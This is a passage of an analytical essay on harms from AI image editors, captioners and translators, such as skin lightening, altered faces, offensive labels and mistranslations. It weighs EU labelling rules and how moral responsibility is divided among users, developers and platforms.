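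In the "homeless man" prank, users added a realistic homeless man to a picture of their own home and sent it to someone, usually a relative such as a parent or partner, as if a stranger had got in. PetaPixel mentions that police forces on both sides of the Atlantic issued warnings in October 2025. Unlike Reingold, the pranksters intended to create a false belief, though they presumably planned to explain the joke within a few minutes. That is long enough for a frightened father to call the police or drive home too fast. The joke also depends on treating a homeless person as a threat, so it can be offensive even after everyone knows the picture is fake.

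### When an edit needs a label

Labelling every edited photo would be useless because nearly every published photo has been adjusted in some way, but without any labels, viewers would have to spot edits like the shoe straps themselves. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act tries to draw a line between these extremes and divides the work between two parties.

The EU AI Act requires providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark generated or manipulated pictures, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Act doesn't define standard editing.

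Under the Act, deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes to viewers. The Act defines deepfakes broadly, as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition doesn't require intent. Work that is evidently artistic or satirical needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. The rule doesn't apply to private, non-professional users, such as a teenager who fools a parent.

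Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. The European Commission asked independent experts to prepare a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, with a final version planned for mid-2026. The first draft, published in December 2025, recommended combining several marking techniques and proposed a common icon for deepfakes. It also distinguished fully AI-generated content from content made by a person with AI assistance.

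Three ordinary edits show how well the line holds.

**Cropping.** An ordinary crop generates nothing, so it falls outside Article 50, but it can still mislead. In January 2020, the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan activist Vanessa Nakate out of a picture taken at Davos, leaving four white climate activists. The agency said the photographer had cropped it to remove a distracting building, and it later apologised. The crop involved no AI and apparently no intent to mislead, yet it gave viewers a false impression of who had been there, much as Stanford's banner did. Rules about AI therefore can't cover every misleading edit, and a photo without an AI label may still mislead.

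*Tools like Apple's photo Clean Up* (Thomson, 2025) describes a feature that highlights distracting people or objects and replaces a selected one with generated background. A tourist who removes strangers from a photo of a cathedral misleads nobody about anything important, but the same kind of tool can remove a scratch from a photo of a damaged parcel or a witness from a photo of a fight. Whether such an edit substantially alters the picture's meaning depends on what someone later uses the picture to prove. The provider has to decide whether to mark the picture before knowing that, so a cautious provider will mark harmless and misleading edits alike.

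**Sharpening a face** is usually standard editing when the portrait is only slightly soft. When the face is only a few pixels wide, the result may show a different person, which is hard to describe as leaving the input substantially unaltered. The user presses the same button in both cases, so the amount of information in the source would be a better guide than the tool's name to whether the edit is standard.

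Marking every image edited with AI can also mislead viewers, sometimes more than the edit does, as happened with a photo that congressman Ro Khanna posted in November 2026. The photo was a real one of him watching football with his father, but he had used AI to blur some family pictures on display in the room. The tool marked the whole image, so detection sites flagged it, and a note under the post labeled it AI-generated. Khanna then posted the original with white boxes over the family pictures, and the sites did not flag that version. Novak (2026), in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*, noticed that the AI had apparently deleted one of the family pictures instead of blurring it, but the football match and the father were real.

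University policies also differ on this question. Stanford's ban on altering pictures of its people with AI is easy to apply, but it would also forbid Khanna's blur. The University of Alabama's *Guidelines for Appropriate Use of AI Generated Media* instead object to adding, removing or moving people or things in ways that distort a picture's factual or historical accuracy. That rule requires more judgement, but it is closer to what viewers care about.

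A workable rule might be that an edit needs a visible label if it changes something viewers would rely on to believe the publisher's claim. Reingold's sharpening would need a label because her claim was about the bag and the shoes, but Khanna's blur would not, because nobody had to see the family pictures to believe that he watched the game. The label should name the change, for example "AI sharpened this photo and may have altered details of the clothing", because "made with AI" would apply equally to both photos.

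Under such a rule, publishers would judge their own edits, and some would do so leniently. They also cannot foresee every later use. A family might sharpen a snapshot of a street party for an album and have no reason to label it. Years later, a lawyer might want to know whether the man at the back was the defendant. Only the original file could help, and it might show his face as just a few grey blocks.

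## Changes and captions that nobody asked for

An AI image editor has to invent detail when a face is only a few grey blocks, but it may also alter a face that is clear. Naomi Bowman, who has sight in only one eye, asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photo of herself. She told the BBC, in *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, that it "changed my face completely and evened out my eyes". She told it that she had an eye condition and to leave her face alone, but that didn't help. Blurring the background was harmless, so all the harm came from a change she hadn't asked for.

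Bowman found the picture funny at first and now finds it sad. Smith (2026), in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, similarly describes laughing off what an AI tool had done to her face, then beginning to see herself differently.

### What fills the gaps in an instruction

A photo contains far more than any instruction mentions. Someone who asks for a professional headshot usually doesn't specify the light, the collar or the shape of the nose, so the editor has to settle them all. It can follow the source, or it can drift towards whatever was common in its training pictures. Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, separates these two influences on the distribution p(x | y, c) that an editor approximates:

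p(x | y, c) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(x | c)

Here x is a possible result, y is the source and c is the instruction. The first factor on the right measures how well the result fits this source. The second measures how common such a picture is for that instruction.

Suppose a woman with brown skin uploads a selfie taken in a room with a yellow lamp. The lamp makes her skin tone hard to judge, so the photo fits a brown-skinned result only three times as well as a light-skinned one. If light-skinned people were six times as common in the headshots the model learned from, the odds of a brown-skinned result against a light-skinned one are 3 to 6, and the editor will lighten her skin in two out of three attempts. In daylight, the photo might fit the brown-skinned result a hundred times as well, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

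These numbers are invented, and an editor doesn't calculate the two factors separately. But the example shows how the same editor can preserve a face in one photo and change it in the next, and why people who look unlike the typical training picture are more likely to have their faces changed. The same tendency towards common faces is probably why PULSE made Barack Obama look white.

In an early case, in April 2017, users of the selfie app FaceApp noticed that its "hot" filter lightened their skin. They had asked to look more attractive, and the filter in effect equated that with having lighter skin. The company's founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised and blamed bias in the training pictures. FaceApp first renamed the filter "spark", which removed the implication that paler skin was more attractive, but the filter still lightened skin.

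In July 2023, Rona Wang, an Asian American graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uploaded a photo of herself in an MIT sweatshirt to the image service Playground AI and asked for a professional LinkedIn profile picture. The result gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. Playground's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied that the model couldn't follow such instructions well and would pick something generic. His explanation of the mechanism is fair, but it also means that the model's generic professional was white.

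### Lighter skin in thousands of portraits

Seo and colleagues tested whether changes like the one in Wang's picture follow a pattern. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They wrote 20 instructions. Ten asked for an occupation, such as a senior executive, a surgeon, a cleaner or a fashion model. The other ten concerned age, disability and other forms of vulnerability, for example showing the person as a wheelchair user or near a sign for priority seating. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

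Three openly available editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) applied every instruction to every portrait, producing 5,040 results. Two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared the results with the original portraits and scored the changes from 1 to 5.

By these scores, the editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71 percent of results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people. Some of this may be flattering light, since the editors lightened many White faces too. Dark skin also has more room to become lighter. Neither explanation accounts for changes to facial features, which the researchers scored separately as a change of apparent race. Across the three editors, apparent race changed in 14 percent of results for Indian faces and 1 percent for White faces, and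 no editor changed it more often for White faces than for any other group.

| Person in the source | Apparent race changed, Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
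| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A score of 3, which meant that some features had changed but the result was ambiguous, was enough to count as a change. Each racial group also had only 12 people, so the order of the groups could easily change with other portraits. The gap between White people and most other groups is much less likely to be due to chance.

Human raters gave lower scores for skin lightening than the AI models did. Thirty people scored 500 of the results, with three raters for each picture. On the skin scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. The human averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. The human raters therefore saw roughly a third as much lightening, so the figure of 62 to 71 percent probably overstates what a viewer would notice. The AI scores may be higher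 partly because the researchers gave the models each source's race label along with the pictures. The human scores still differed significantly by race, and they showed about as much change in apparent race as the AI scores did.

A further experiment on gender is less convincing. Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors 50 sentences about people in various jobs and report that 84 and 86 percent of the results matched the gender stereotype for the job. But most of the sentences contain a "he" or "she" that also matches the stereotype. In one, a chief executive likes a hairdresser "because he liked the hairstyles provided". An editor that draws a man for this sentence may be following the pronoun rather than a stereotype.

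Seo and colleagues don't name a cause for the lightening. Biased training pictures are the most obvious explanation, but developers also adjust editors after the main training, for instance by rewarding results that people like. If people prefer bright portraits, that step could teach editors to lighten faces even if the training pictures were balanced. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train several editors that differ in only one respect.

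### Describing the face in the instruction

If the unrequested changes come from what an instruction leaves unspecified, a user could specify more. Seo and colleagues had Gemini describe seven features of each source image: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair, and anything distinctive, such as glasses or a birthmark. They put a sentence such as "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones" before the original instruction. They described visible features and avoided racial labels, which might have introduced stereotypes.

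For FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed faces most, the researchers report that the extra sentence lowered the score for change of apparent race by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These numbers can't all be correct average reductions. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, which were almost equal in size, but the editor's score averaged only 1.62 without the extra sentence, on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The direction is more credible than the size, because the human raters also saw less unwanted change with the extra sentence.

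Adding the sentence lowered scores for carrying out the requested edit by an average of 0.43 points, presumably because an editor that preserves more of the source also changes less of what it should change. People whose faces the editor tends to alter also have to do extra work to get the service that others get without trying. Seo and colleagues conclude that developers should make editors preserve a person's features unless the user asks for a change.

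Describing a feature also helps only if the model can draw it. In the summer of 2025, Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia, uploaded a full-length photo of herself to ChatGPT and specified that her left arm ended below the elbow. The images showed her with two arms, or with one arm and a metal device. By early October ChatGPT could draw her accurately, and OpenAI told the BBC that it had made "meaningful improvements" to the model and was adding more diverse examples to reduce bias. Smith's case suggests that developers can fix some of these failures, though she got an accurate picture only after months had passed and a journalist had asked about the problem.

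The editors in the portrait experiment also sometimes failed to make a requested change. One was asked to show an Indian woman in her fifties as a wheelchair user and returned almost the same picture. Step1X-Edit made little or none of the requested change in 22 percent of its results. The human raters thought all three editors followed requests less fully than the AI scores suggested.

### A million edits of celebrity photos

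A larger evaluation seems at first to suggest the opposite. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) found that, for most editors, gender and skin tone made little or no difference to how well the editor carried out the instruction. The researchers gave six editors about a thousand photos of celebrities and had each editor make four changes in a row, drawn from a list of 169 hairstyles, hair colours, beards, hats, glasses and head positions. They evaluated about a million images.

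The editors differed much more in how often they made unrequested changes, with an average of about 25 for every 100 instructions. FLUX.1-dev, which its developer built mainly for making new pictures, made more than 60, while the averages for the others ranged from 14 to 28. Many of these changes seem to happen because certain features often appear together in training pictures. For example, several editors straightened people's hair when asked only for a bob cut, and some added a handlebar moustache to mutton chops.

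Dark-skinned men had the most unrequested changes in nearly every test. When asked to edit hair, five of the editors made 32 to 50 such changes per 100 instructions for images of dark-skinned men, compared with 15 to 29 for whichever group had the second most. Older faces also had more unrequested changes than younger ones in most cases.

Part of the gap between men and women may come from the method. Two of the eight features the researchers tracked were beards and moustaches, which give an editor more to get wrong on a man's face. That wouldn't explain why dark-skinned men fared worse than light-skinned men. The software that identified the features is a more serious concern. Its labels matched those of human annotators only about 80 percent of the time, so some of the 25 changes may be labelling mistakes. If it made more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, it would exaggerate the difference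 between skin tones. The sample is also small, with 16 dark-skinned men and 15 dark-skinned women in the photos with skin-tone labels.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Nair and colleagues counted a new hat or hair colour as an unrequested change, but they didn't track skin tone, so they would not have counted lightened skin. They also used face-recognition software to measure how closely each face resembled the celebrity. That score would probably miss some lightening too, because developers design such software to recognise people in different light. The instructions also differed. "Make the person's hair color crimson red" specifies one change, while "present the person as a senior executive" leaves room to change almost everything in the picture.

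The finding that editors carry out requested edits about equally well for most groups is consistent with the finding that they lighten skin. In both studies, the inequality was mainly in changes the editors made beyond the request, so a developer that tested only whether each requested edit succeeded would miss most of it.

### Scars, skin conditions and disputed causes

Collections of test photos often label race but rarely label scars or rare skin conditions, so the evidence on those comes mostly from individual cases. In October 2026, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photos of people with visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences from the first photo and left clothing and hair unchanged.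 Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photo, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

These tests are less clear examples of added harm than Bowman's photo, because the tester asked for a change to the person and the tools made it precisely. The tester didn't define "normal", and three tools treated it as a face without the scar or condition. The result is better described as requested harm, but the same assumption can damage a face when nobody has asked for such a change. Two photos are also too few to establish how often any of these tools would comply.

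The campaigner Katie Piper had hundreds of operations after an acid attack in 2008. Someone uploaded her photo to Grok and asked it to "fix her face". PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI as it's used to make her 'look normal'* (2026) reports that she shared the picture to raise awareness and said she didn't need reassurance herself. She was concerned about a teenager or a newly injured person receiving such a picture before they had rebuilt their confidence.

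Removing a scar can still be acceptable when the person in the photo wants it gone. She might cover it with make-up for the same reason, and refusing would treat her own choice as an insult to her. But she can name the mark she wants removed, so the tool doesn't need to pick out flaws in her face.

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Wales, did not ask for her photo to be altered. She has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that causes blistering and thick skin. A photo of her in a workplace newsletter showed smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. "I don't know who that person is", she recalled thinking. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures in the newsletter. The design company Canva said that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into the case. The cause remains unknown.

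The cause was also in dispute when the Australian broadcaster Nine News altered a photo of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, in January 2024. On air, her breasts were larger than in the original and her midriff was bare, although she had been wearing a dress. Nine apologised and said that automation in Adobe's Photoshop had made the changes when its staff resized the photo. Adobe replied that a person would have had to intervene and approve such changes. Both accounts can be partly true. A tool that extends a cropped photo has to generate whatever lay outside the frame, and it may well have generated a revealing outfit for a young woman. But somebody at Nine still chose to broadcast the result, and a glance at the original would have revealed the changes. Purcell said that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male politician.

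In some cases, the user doesn't give an instruction. In *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people out*, Foley (2026) covers complaints from users that platforms had generated or edited photos without their consent. Those users couldn't have avoided the problem by wording a request better, because the platform had decided to change their pictures.

### Labels that insult

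Software can also add an insulting label to a photo without changing the image. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos, which automatically sorts pictures by what they show, had filed photos of him and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label.

That removal was still in effect in 2018, when Wired magazine tested the service with a large collection of animal photos. The service found many species but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The New York Times repeated the test in 2023, and Google Photos still couldn't find a gorilla. Apple's equivalent couldn't either. Former Google employees told the newspaper that the original training collection had contained too few photos of Black people.

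Leaving out the "gorilla" label is defensible as a policy, though critics are right that, in a technical sense, Google never solved the problem. If the software confused only one face in ten million, a service that held a billion faces would still produce about a hundred of these insults, each repeating one of the oldest racist slurs. Blocking the label means that people can't find their zoo photos by typing "gorilla", which is a minor nuisance. The block would be harder to defend in a tool that describes pictures to blind people, who would get no answer, or a wrong one, about the animal in front of them.

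Other companies had ample warning, but in 2021 Facebook automatically asked users who had watched a British newspaper's video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Facebook called this an unacceptable error, apologised and switched off its topic recommendation feature.

Deleting a label works when software chooses from a fixed list. A modern captioning model writes free text, so it can make the same comparison in many ways, and a developer can't prevent them all by blocking a few words.

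### Bias in longer descriptions

Recent research suggests that open insults are now rare in generated captions, though smaller differences remain. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a collection of about 400 million web pictures used to train image models. It generated new captions for people in the pictures, then measured how positive the wording was and how often it included crime-related words. Crime-related words were nearly three times as common in captions of men as of women.

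That ratio doesn't show that the captions were wrong. Men may appear in more pictures of arrests, and the researchers point out that a keyword can have a harmless second meaning or appear as text in the picture. They also note that pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict, so a grim caption may only report what is there. An equally grim caption on a wedding photo would add harm. Because crime words were rare overall and the wording was mostly positive, the researchers judged the captions "overall safe". But longer captions have more room for pleasant words, so a positive average could hide an occasional nasty phrase.

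Separating the face from the scene requires pictures that differ only in the face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such pictures with one of Google's image editors. They started with 48 photos of people in six occupations, including doctors, cooks and lawyers, and made ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders. Clothes, pose and background were meant to stay the same. Because the editor might have changed more than the face, they checked the pictures for problems such as altered expressions. They also found that 97.9 percent of the pictures showed the intended race and gender.

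They then showed pairs of these pictures to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared better educated and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and an answer counted only if the model chose the same person both times. The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On income, they often favoured White men and rarely favoured Black women.

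A request for a caption doesn't force this kind of choice. A model describing a doctor can leave out her income, and even in the experiment, Chen and colleagues had to discard 19 percent of the comparisons, mainly because models refused to choose. The experiment therefore shows that the models associate faces with status, but not how often this association affects their descriptions. It could do so in small ways, such as when a model calls one man in a suit "an executive" and another "a man in a suit". Neither caption is false, and a reader who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

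### Mistranslations of users' posts

Translation can also add harm. A model that mistranslates a harmless post can make the writer appear to have said something offensive, whereas the harm in a faithful translation of a racist leaflet was already in the source. On Meta's platforms, readers often see a translation that the writer didn't request or check, and may not be able to read.

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020, Facebook's English translations of Burmese posts rendered his name as "Mr Shithole". Facebook explained that its Burmese data didn't include his name, so the system had guessed. It replaced a word it had not learned with one it had, much as an image editor does when it gives an unusual face more common features.

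In October 2023, Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into the English version of some users' profiles. The profiles combined the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". The news site 404 Media reported the error, and Meta apologised and said it had fixed it. Meta didn't explain publicly where the word had come from. One guess is that the system learned from news reports in which "Palestinian" and "terrorist" appeared together.

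A mistranslation can misrepresent someone without involving a slur. In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada about the death of the actress B. Saroja Devi. Facebook translated the post into English as an announcement that he himself had died. A chief minister can correct such an error within hours because journalists will report the correction.

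In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself leaning on a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police arrested him on suspicion of planning an attack and released him after several hours, once they realised the mistake. No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest.

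## Who is morally responsible: user, developer or platform

The construction worker was arrested after he posted the photo, Facebook mistranslated the caption, and police officers acted on the translation without checking it. The arrest would probably not have happened if any of them had acted differently, but the worker is clearly not to blame for it.

The word "responsible" can refer to causes, blame or duties. In the everyday sense, people cause a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. They are to blame if they caused it in a way that makes criticism or resentment fair. They have a duty if they owe someone an action, such as repairing the harm or preventing another. Duties don't always depend on blame. Blomfield (2023), writing about climate change, points out that a duty to help remedy a problem can come from being at fault, causing the problem or benefiting from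 it. Facebook could therefore owe the worker an apology and a better translation system even if none of its engineers had been careless.

Blame has stricter conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three that most accounts share: a causal connection that includes some control, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. For AI edits, it helps to separate control from contribution and to spell out what freedom requires:

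- **Contribution.** The person did something, or failed to do something, that helped bring about the harm.
- **Knowledge.** They knew that harm was likely, or would have known if they had taken reasonable care.
- **Control.** They could influence whether it happened.
- **A reasonable alternative.** They could have acted differently at a cost that others can fairly expect them to bear.

Suppose a tourist brightens a photo of a market and posts it. A violent man recognises his former wife at a stall in the background and learns where she now lives. The tourist contributed to this, controlled the posting and could have cropped the picture, but she isn't to blame, because she had no way of knowing. If the woman writes to her and the tourist still leaves the photo up, the tourist meets all four conditions.

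### The user chose the source and the change

The usual defence of AI companies treats an image editor as a neutral tool:

1. The user chose the picture or text and decided what should happen to it.
2. The tool only carried out that decision, and would have made something harmless for a user with a harmless purpose.
3. When someone freely uses a neutral tool to do harm, the blame belongs to that person and not to the tool's supplier.
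4. So the user is to blame, and the developer and the platform are not.

X took roughly this position in January 2026, when it answered complaints about Grok by blaming the users who prompted it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that the response offered no apology for how Grok worked. Under xAI's terms, which Bouchaud quotes, users "own and are responsible for" what they generate. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of several generative AI services and found that all of them made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules.

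The argument is most convincing for requested harm. A man who uploads a colleague's portrait and asks for her in a swimsuit knows whose picture it is and what he is asking for, and he could choose not to ask. CIR found that prolific accounts on X made "substantive proportions" of the abusive requests it collected, though it published no percentage. Someone who keeps making such requests can't plausibly call them a mistake. CIR also expected to find that people had opened new accounts to avoid accountability. Six of the twenty most active accounts had joined in 2025, but others were older, so at least some users apparently saw no need to do this.

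These findings support blaming the heaviest users, but not blaming only them. CIR's sample covered a single hour, so an account that happened to be busy then could rank high. In Bouchaud's larger sample, users had requested fewer than three images each on average, although many of those images were harmless. Banning twenty accounts would probably have left much of the abuse in place. The heaviest users' activity also counts against X, since a company can easily notice an account that makes one abusive request after another.

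The third premise also wrongly assumes that blaming the user leaves no blame for anyone else. If two burglars rob a house together, each is fully to blame. *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility*, an article about health, argues that people make real choices, but in conditions that governments and large companies help to shape, so the individuals and the institutions can both be responsible for the result.

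The tool is not entirely neutral either. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool" but also sets out requests that it should refuse. Unlike a hammer's maker, who cannot make the hammer stop before it hits a person, a developer that can make its product refuse some requests has to decide which ones, and it can decide badly.

With carried harm, the user's purpose matters more than the instruction. A moderator and a propagandist may request a translation of the same racist leaflet, but only the propagandist is to blame when the translation reaches new readers. The propagandist is at fault for distributing it, and perhaps for requesting it as a step towards doing so.

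The argument fails for most added harm, because the user didn't choose the change. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how people traditionally divide responsibility for machines. An operator who follows a machine's manual accepts responsibility for what the machine normally does, because the manual gives her the knowledge to control it. She is responsible if she burns down her house while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Naomi Bowman's case was like the exploding candle, because she asked for a blurred background and got a portrait with a different face.

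By this standard, the services use their terms to try to shift responsibility to users without providing the manual that would justify it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* found that the terms list forbidden inputs and outputs but don't describe the inputs, outputs or situations a service is suitable for. They also don't explain how users can control the results they are liable for.

Users become responsible for added harm once they can see it and choose to publish the result, as the staff at Nine News and Stanford did. Bowman objected instead, so she is not to blame.

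### The developer could foresee the harm and prevent it

A different argument concerns what the developer knew before anyone made a request:

1. The developer could foresee that its model would produce a certain kind of harm.
2. It could have prevented much of that harm cheaply, without blocking many legitimate requests.
3. Anyone who can foresee serious harm from their own product and prevent it cheaply has a duty to do so.
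4. So a developer that failed to prevent it is partly to blame.

This argument is most convincing when there is little reason to blame the user. When an editor lightens someone's skin, the user sees one altered portrait, but the developer can test the editor on thousands of portraits before release, as Seo and colleagues did afterwards. Users can also do only so much to prevent the problem. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that a model's outputs will keep reflecting the biases of its training "however carefully the prompt is constructed", and that responsibility therefore can't rest on the user alone.

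The word "cheaply" is the weak point, because a developer may not know how to stop unwanted changes without making the editor worse at wanted ones. But it can at least warn users that the editor may alter faces, and suggest that they compare the result with the original. A warning takes very little effort, so a developer that knows about the problem has a poor excuse for not giving one.

Some of the bias began outside the company. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests that when an AI system picks up a bias from a language, all its speakers, past and present, may share responsibility. That may be right about the bias's origin, but it doesn't excuse the developer, because English speakers did not choose the training data or sell the editor.

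When a user requests something harmful, the developer can reply that the harm depended on the user's free choice. By ordinary moral standards, this defence has some weight. A shop that hires out ladders is not to blame when one customer in ten thousand uses a ladder for a burglary, but it is to blame if the customer explains the plan first and the shop hands over the ladder anyway. Grok was in much the same position in the Reuters test, and its rivals' refusals suggest that xAI had a reasonable alternative.

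More than half of the requests CIR collected contained similar or repeated wording whose only use was to undress or degrade someone. Blocking that wording would have inconvenienced few other users, though some abusers would have found new words.

The developer has a better defence when the harm depends on facts that aren't in the picture or the instruction. If a daughter captions a photo of her sleeping father "Head of Security", the developer can foresee that some people will lose their jobs over jokes, but not that he will lose his over this one. Preventing it would mean refusing jokes about sleeping relatives, which is too restrictive. The developer's share of the blame for harm from a requested change therefore depends on how much of the harm is apparent from the request.

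The need to allow legitimate work also limits the developer's duty to prevent harm carried over from the user's material. A model asked to translate a hateful leaflet receives the text, so the developer can hardly say that the problem was invisible, but refusing every such translation would block legitimate uses too. The duty to refuse is clearest for material such as sexual images of children, which ordinary users almost never have a legitimate reason to transform.

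Developers that publish their models for anyone to download can't block later requests, so any safeguards they want to rely on have to be in place by the time they publish or be hard to remove afterwards. These developers still bear responsibility, because they had full control when they decided to publish.

### The platform supplied the audience, the ease and the reward

X provided more than a model. The case against a platform of this kind is:

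1. The platform made harmful edits easy to request, showed them to an audience and rewarded the people who requested them with attention.
2. Without this help, there would have been much less harm.
3. A company that knowingly makes wrongdoing easy and rewarding, and gains from it, shares the blame.
4. So the platform is partly to blame.

Tools for making fake nude pictures existed before Grok, but *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (The New York Times) quotes a comment that they never had its "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". The sharp fall in images after X restricted the tool to subscribers supports this comment, since people could still have used other tools. Fortune (2026) attributes part of the problem to the public visibility of Grok's images and part to Elon Musk's promotion of Grok as edgier than its rivals.

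The evidence that X gained is less direct. On 6 January, its head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, but he didn't mention the images, and other events could have contributed to the increase.

A generative AI platform has a weaker case than older platforms for comparing itself to a telephone company, which nobody blames for abusive calls. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of chatbot role-play, explains that older platforms host content that users have created, while a generative platform creates the risky content itself. When Grok answered a request with a new picture in a public thread, X both created the picture and hosted it.

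The platform may also have knowledge that no single user has. One request for a bikini could come from the woman in the photo, but fifty requests from one account about fifty different women almost certainly don't come from the women themselves. CIR recommends that platforms monitor accounts with many sexualised requests and look more closely at new accounts that make them in large numbers. The restriction to subscribers was much criticised, but CIR notes that X can trace paying users more easily and make it harder for them to return after a ban. A platform that has such information and ignores it meets the knowledge condition, even if it knew nothing when it launched the feature, so X's blame grew as the reports came in.

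The platform's role in carried harm is often larger than the editor's. A brightened photo of an injured protester does little damage on the user's phone, but the protester's employer may see it if a platform recommends it to thousands of strangers. The platform usually doesn't know that the protester would object, so it may not be to blame for views before he complains. Once he does, it has a duty to consider removing the photo and would be at fault for ignoring him.

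When a user asks for a harmful picture, the platform's share of responsibility depends on where the picture goes. If a user makes a sexualised picture of a neighbour in a private app and never posts it, the platform has made the picture easy to create but has provided no audience or public reward. It has contributed less to the harm, though it still helped the user wrong her.

In some cases of added harm, the platform is in effect the user. The construction worker chose only the words "good morning" for his caption, and Facebook translated them without his asking and chose which readers would see the translation. The argument that blames whoever chose the source and the change therefore applies to Facebook.

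### Whether the model itself can be responsible

If the user didn't ask for a change and the developer didn't intend it, it may seem natural to blame the model. In an early and influential paper on such cases, Matthias argues that people can justly be held responsible for an action only if they have control over it. But some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. In one of his examples, a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this or could have predicted it. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when something goes wrong but no person had enough control to deserve the blame.

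The argument fits image editors only partly. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning in use, but a typical editor's network stays fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same network that users will receive. The random noise at the start of each edit makes the details hard to predict, but the developer can still measure how often the editor changes faces.

Matthias anticipated this reply, and wrote that a statistic about a machine's usual performance does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But people rightly blame a restaurant for serving undercooked chicken, even though it doesn't know which diner will fall ill. Playground AI can likewise be responsible even though nobody there could have known that Rona Wang in particular would get blue eyes. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be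 responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers properly.

He also thought society could not do without learning machines, and gave planetary exploration and medical diagnosis as examples. That is a reason to accept some errors that nobody is to blame for. It is less persuasive for a portrait editor, which a company can delay releasing by a few months with little loss to anyone but itself.

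Even when people are to blame, it can be hard to identify them. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of many hands, one of several barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her ideas to machine learning. One group collects the data, another designs the network, others train and select the model, and a different company may build it into a product. A bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage. An older example in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a slow response to accident reports contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

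When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to assign blame, but they can still be responsible. Cooper and colleagues suggest that many or all of the people involved could be accountable, and that checks at each stage would help show where a harm began. For outsiders, the simplest solution is to hold the company accountable and let it work out which team made the mistake. Bowman, for example, can complain to OpenAI without knowing who chose the training pictures.

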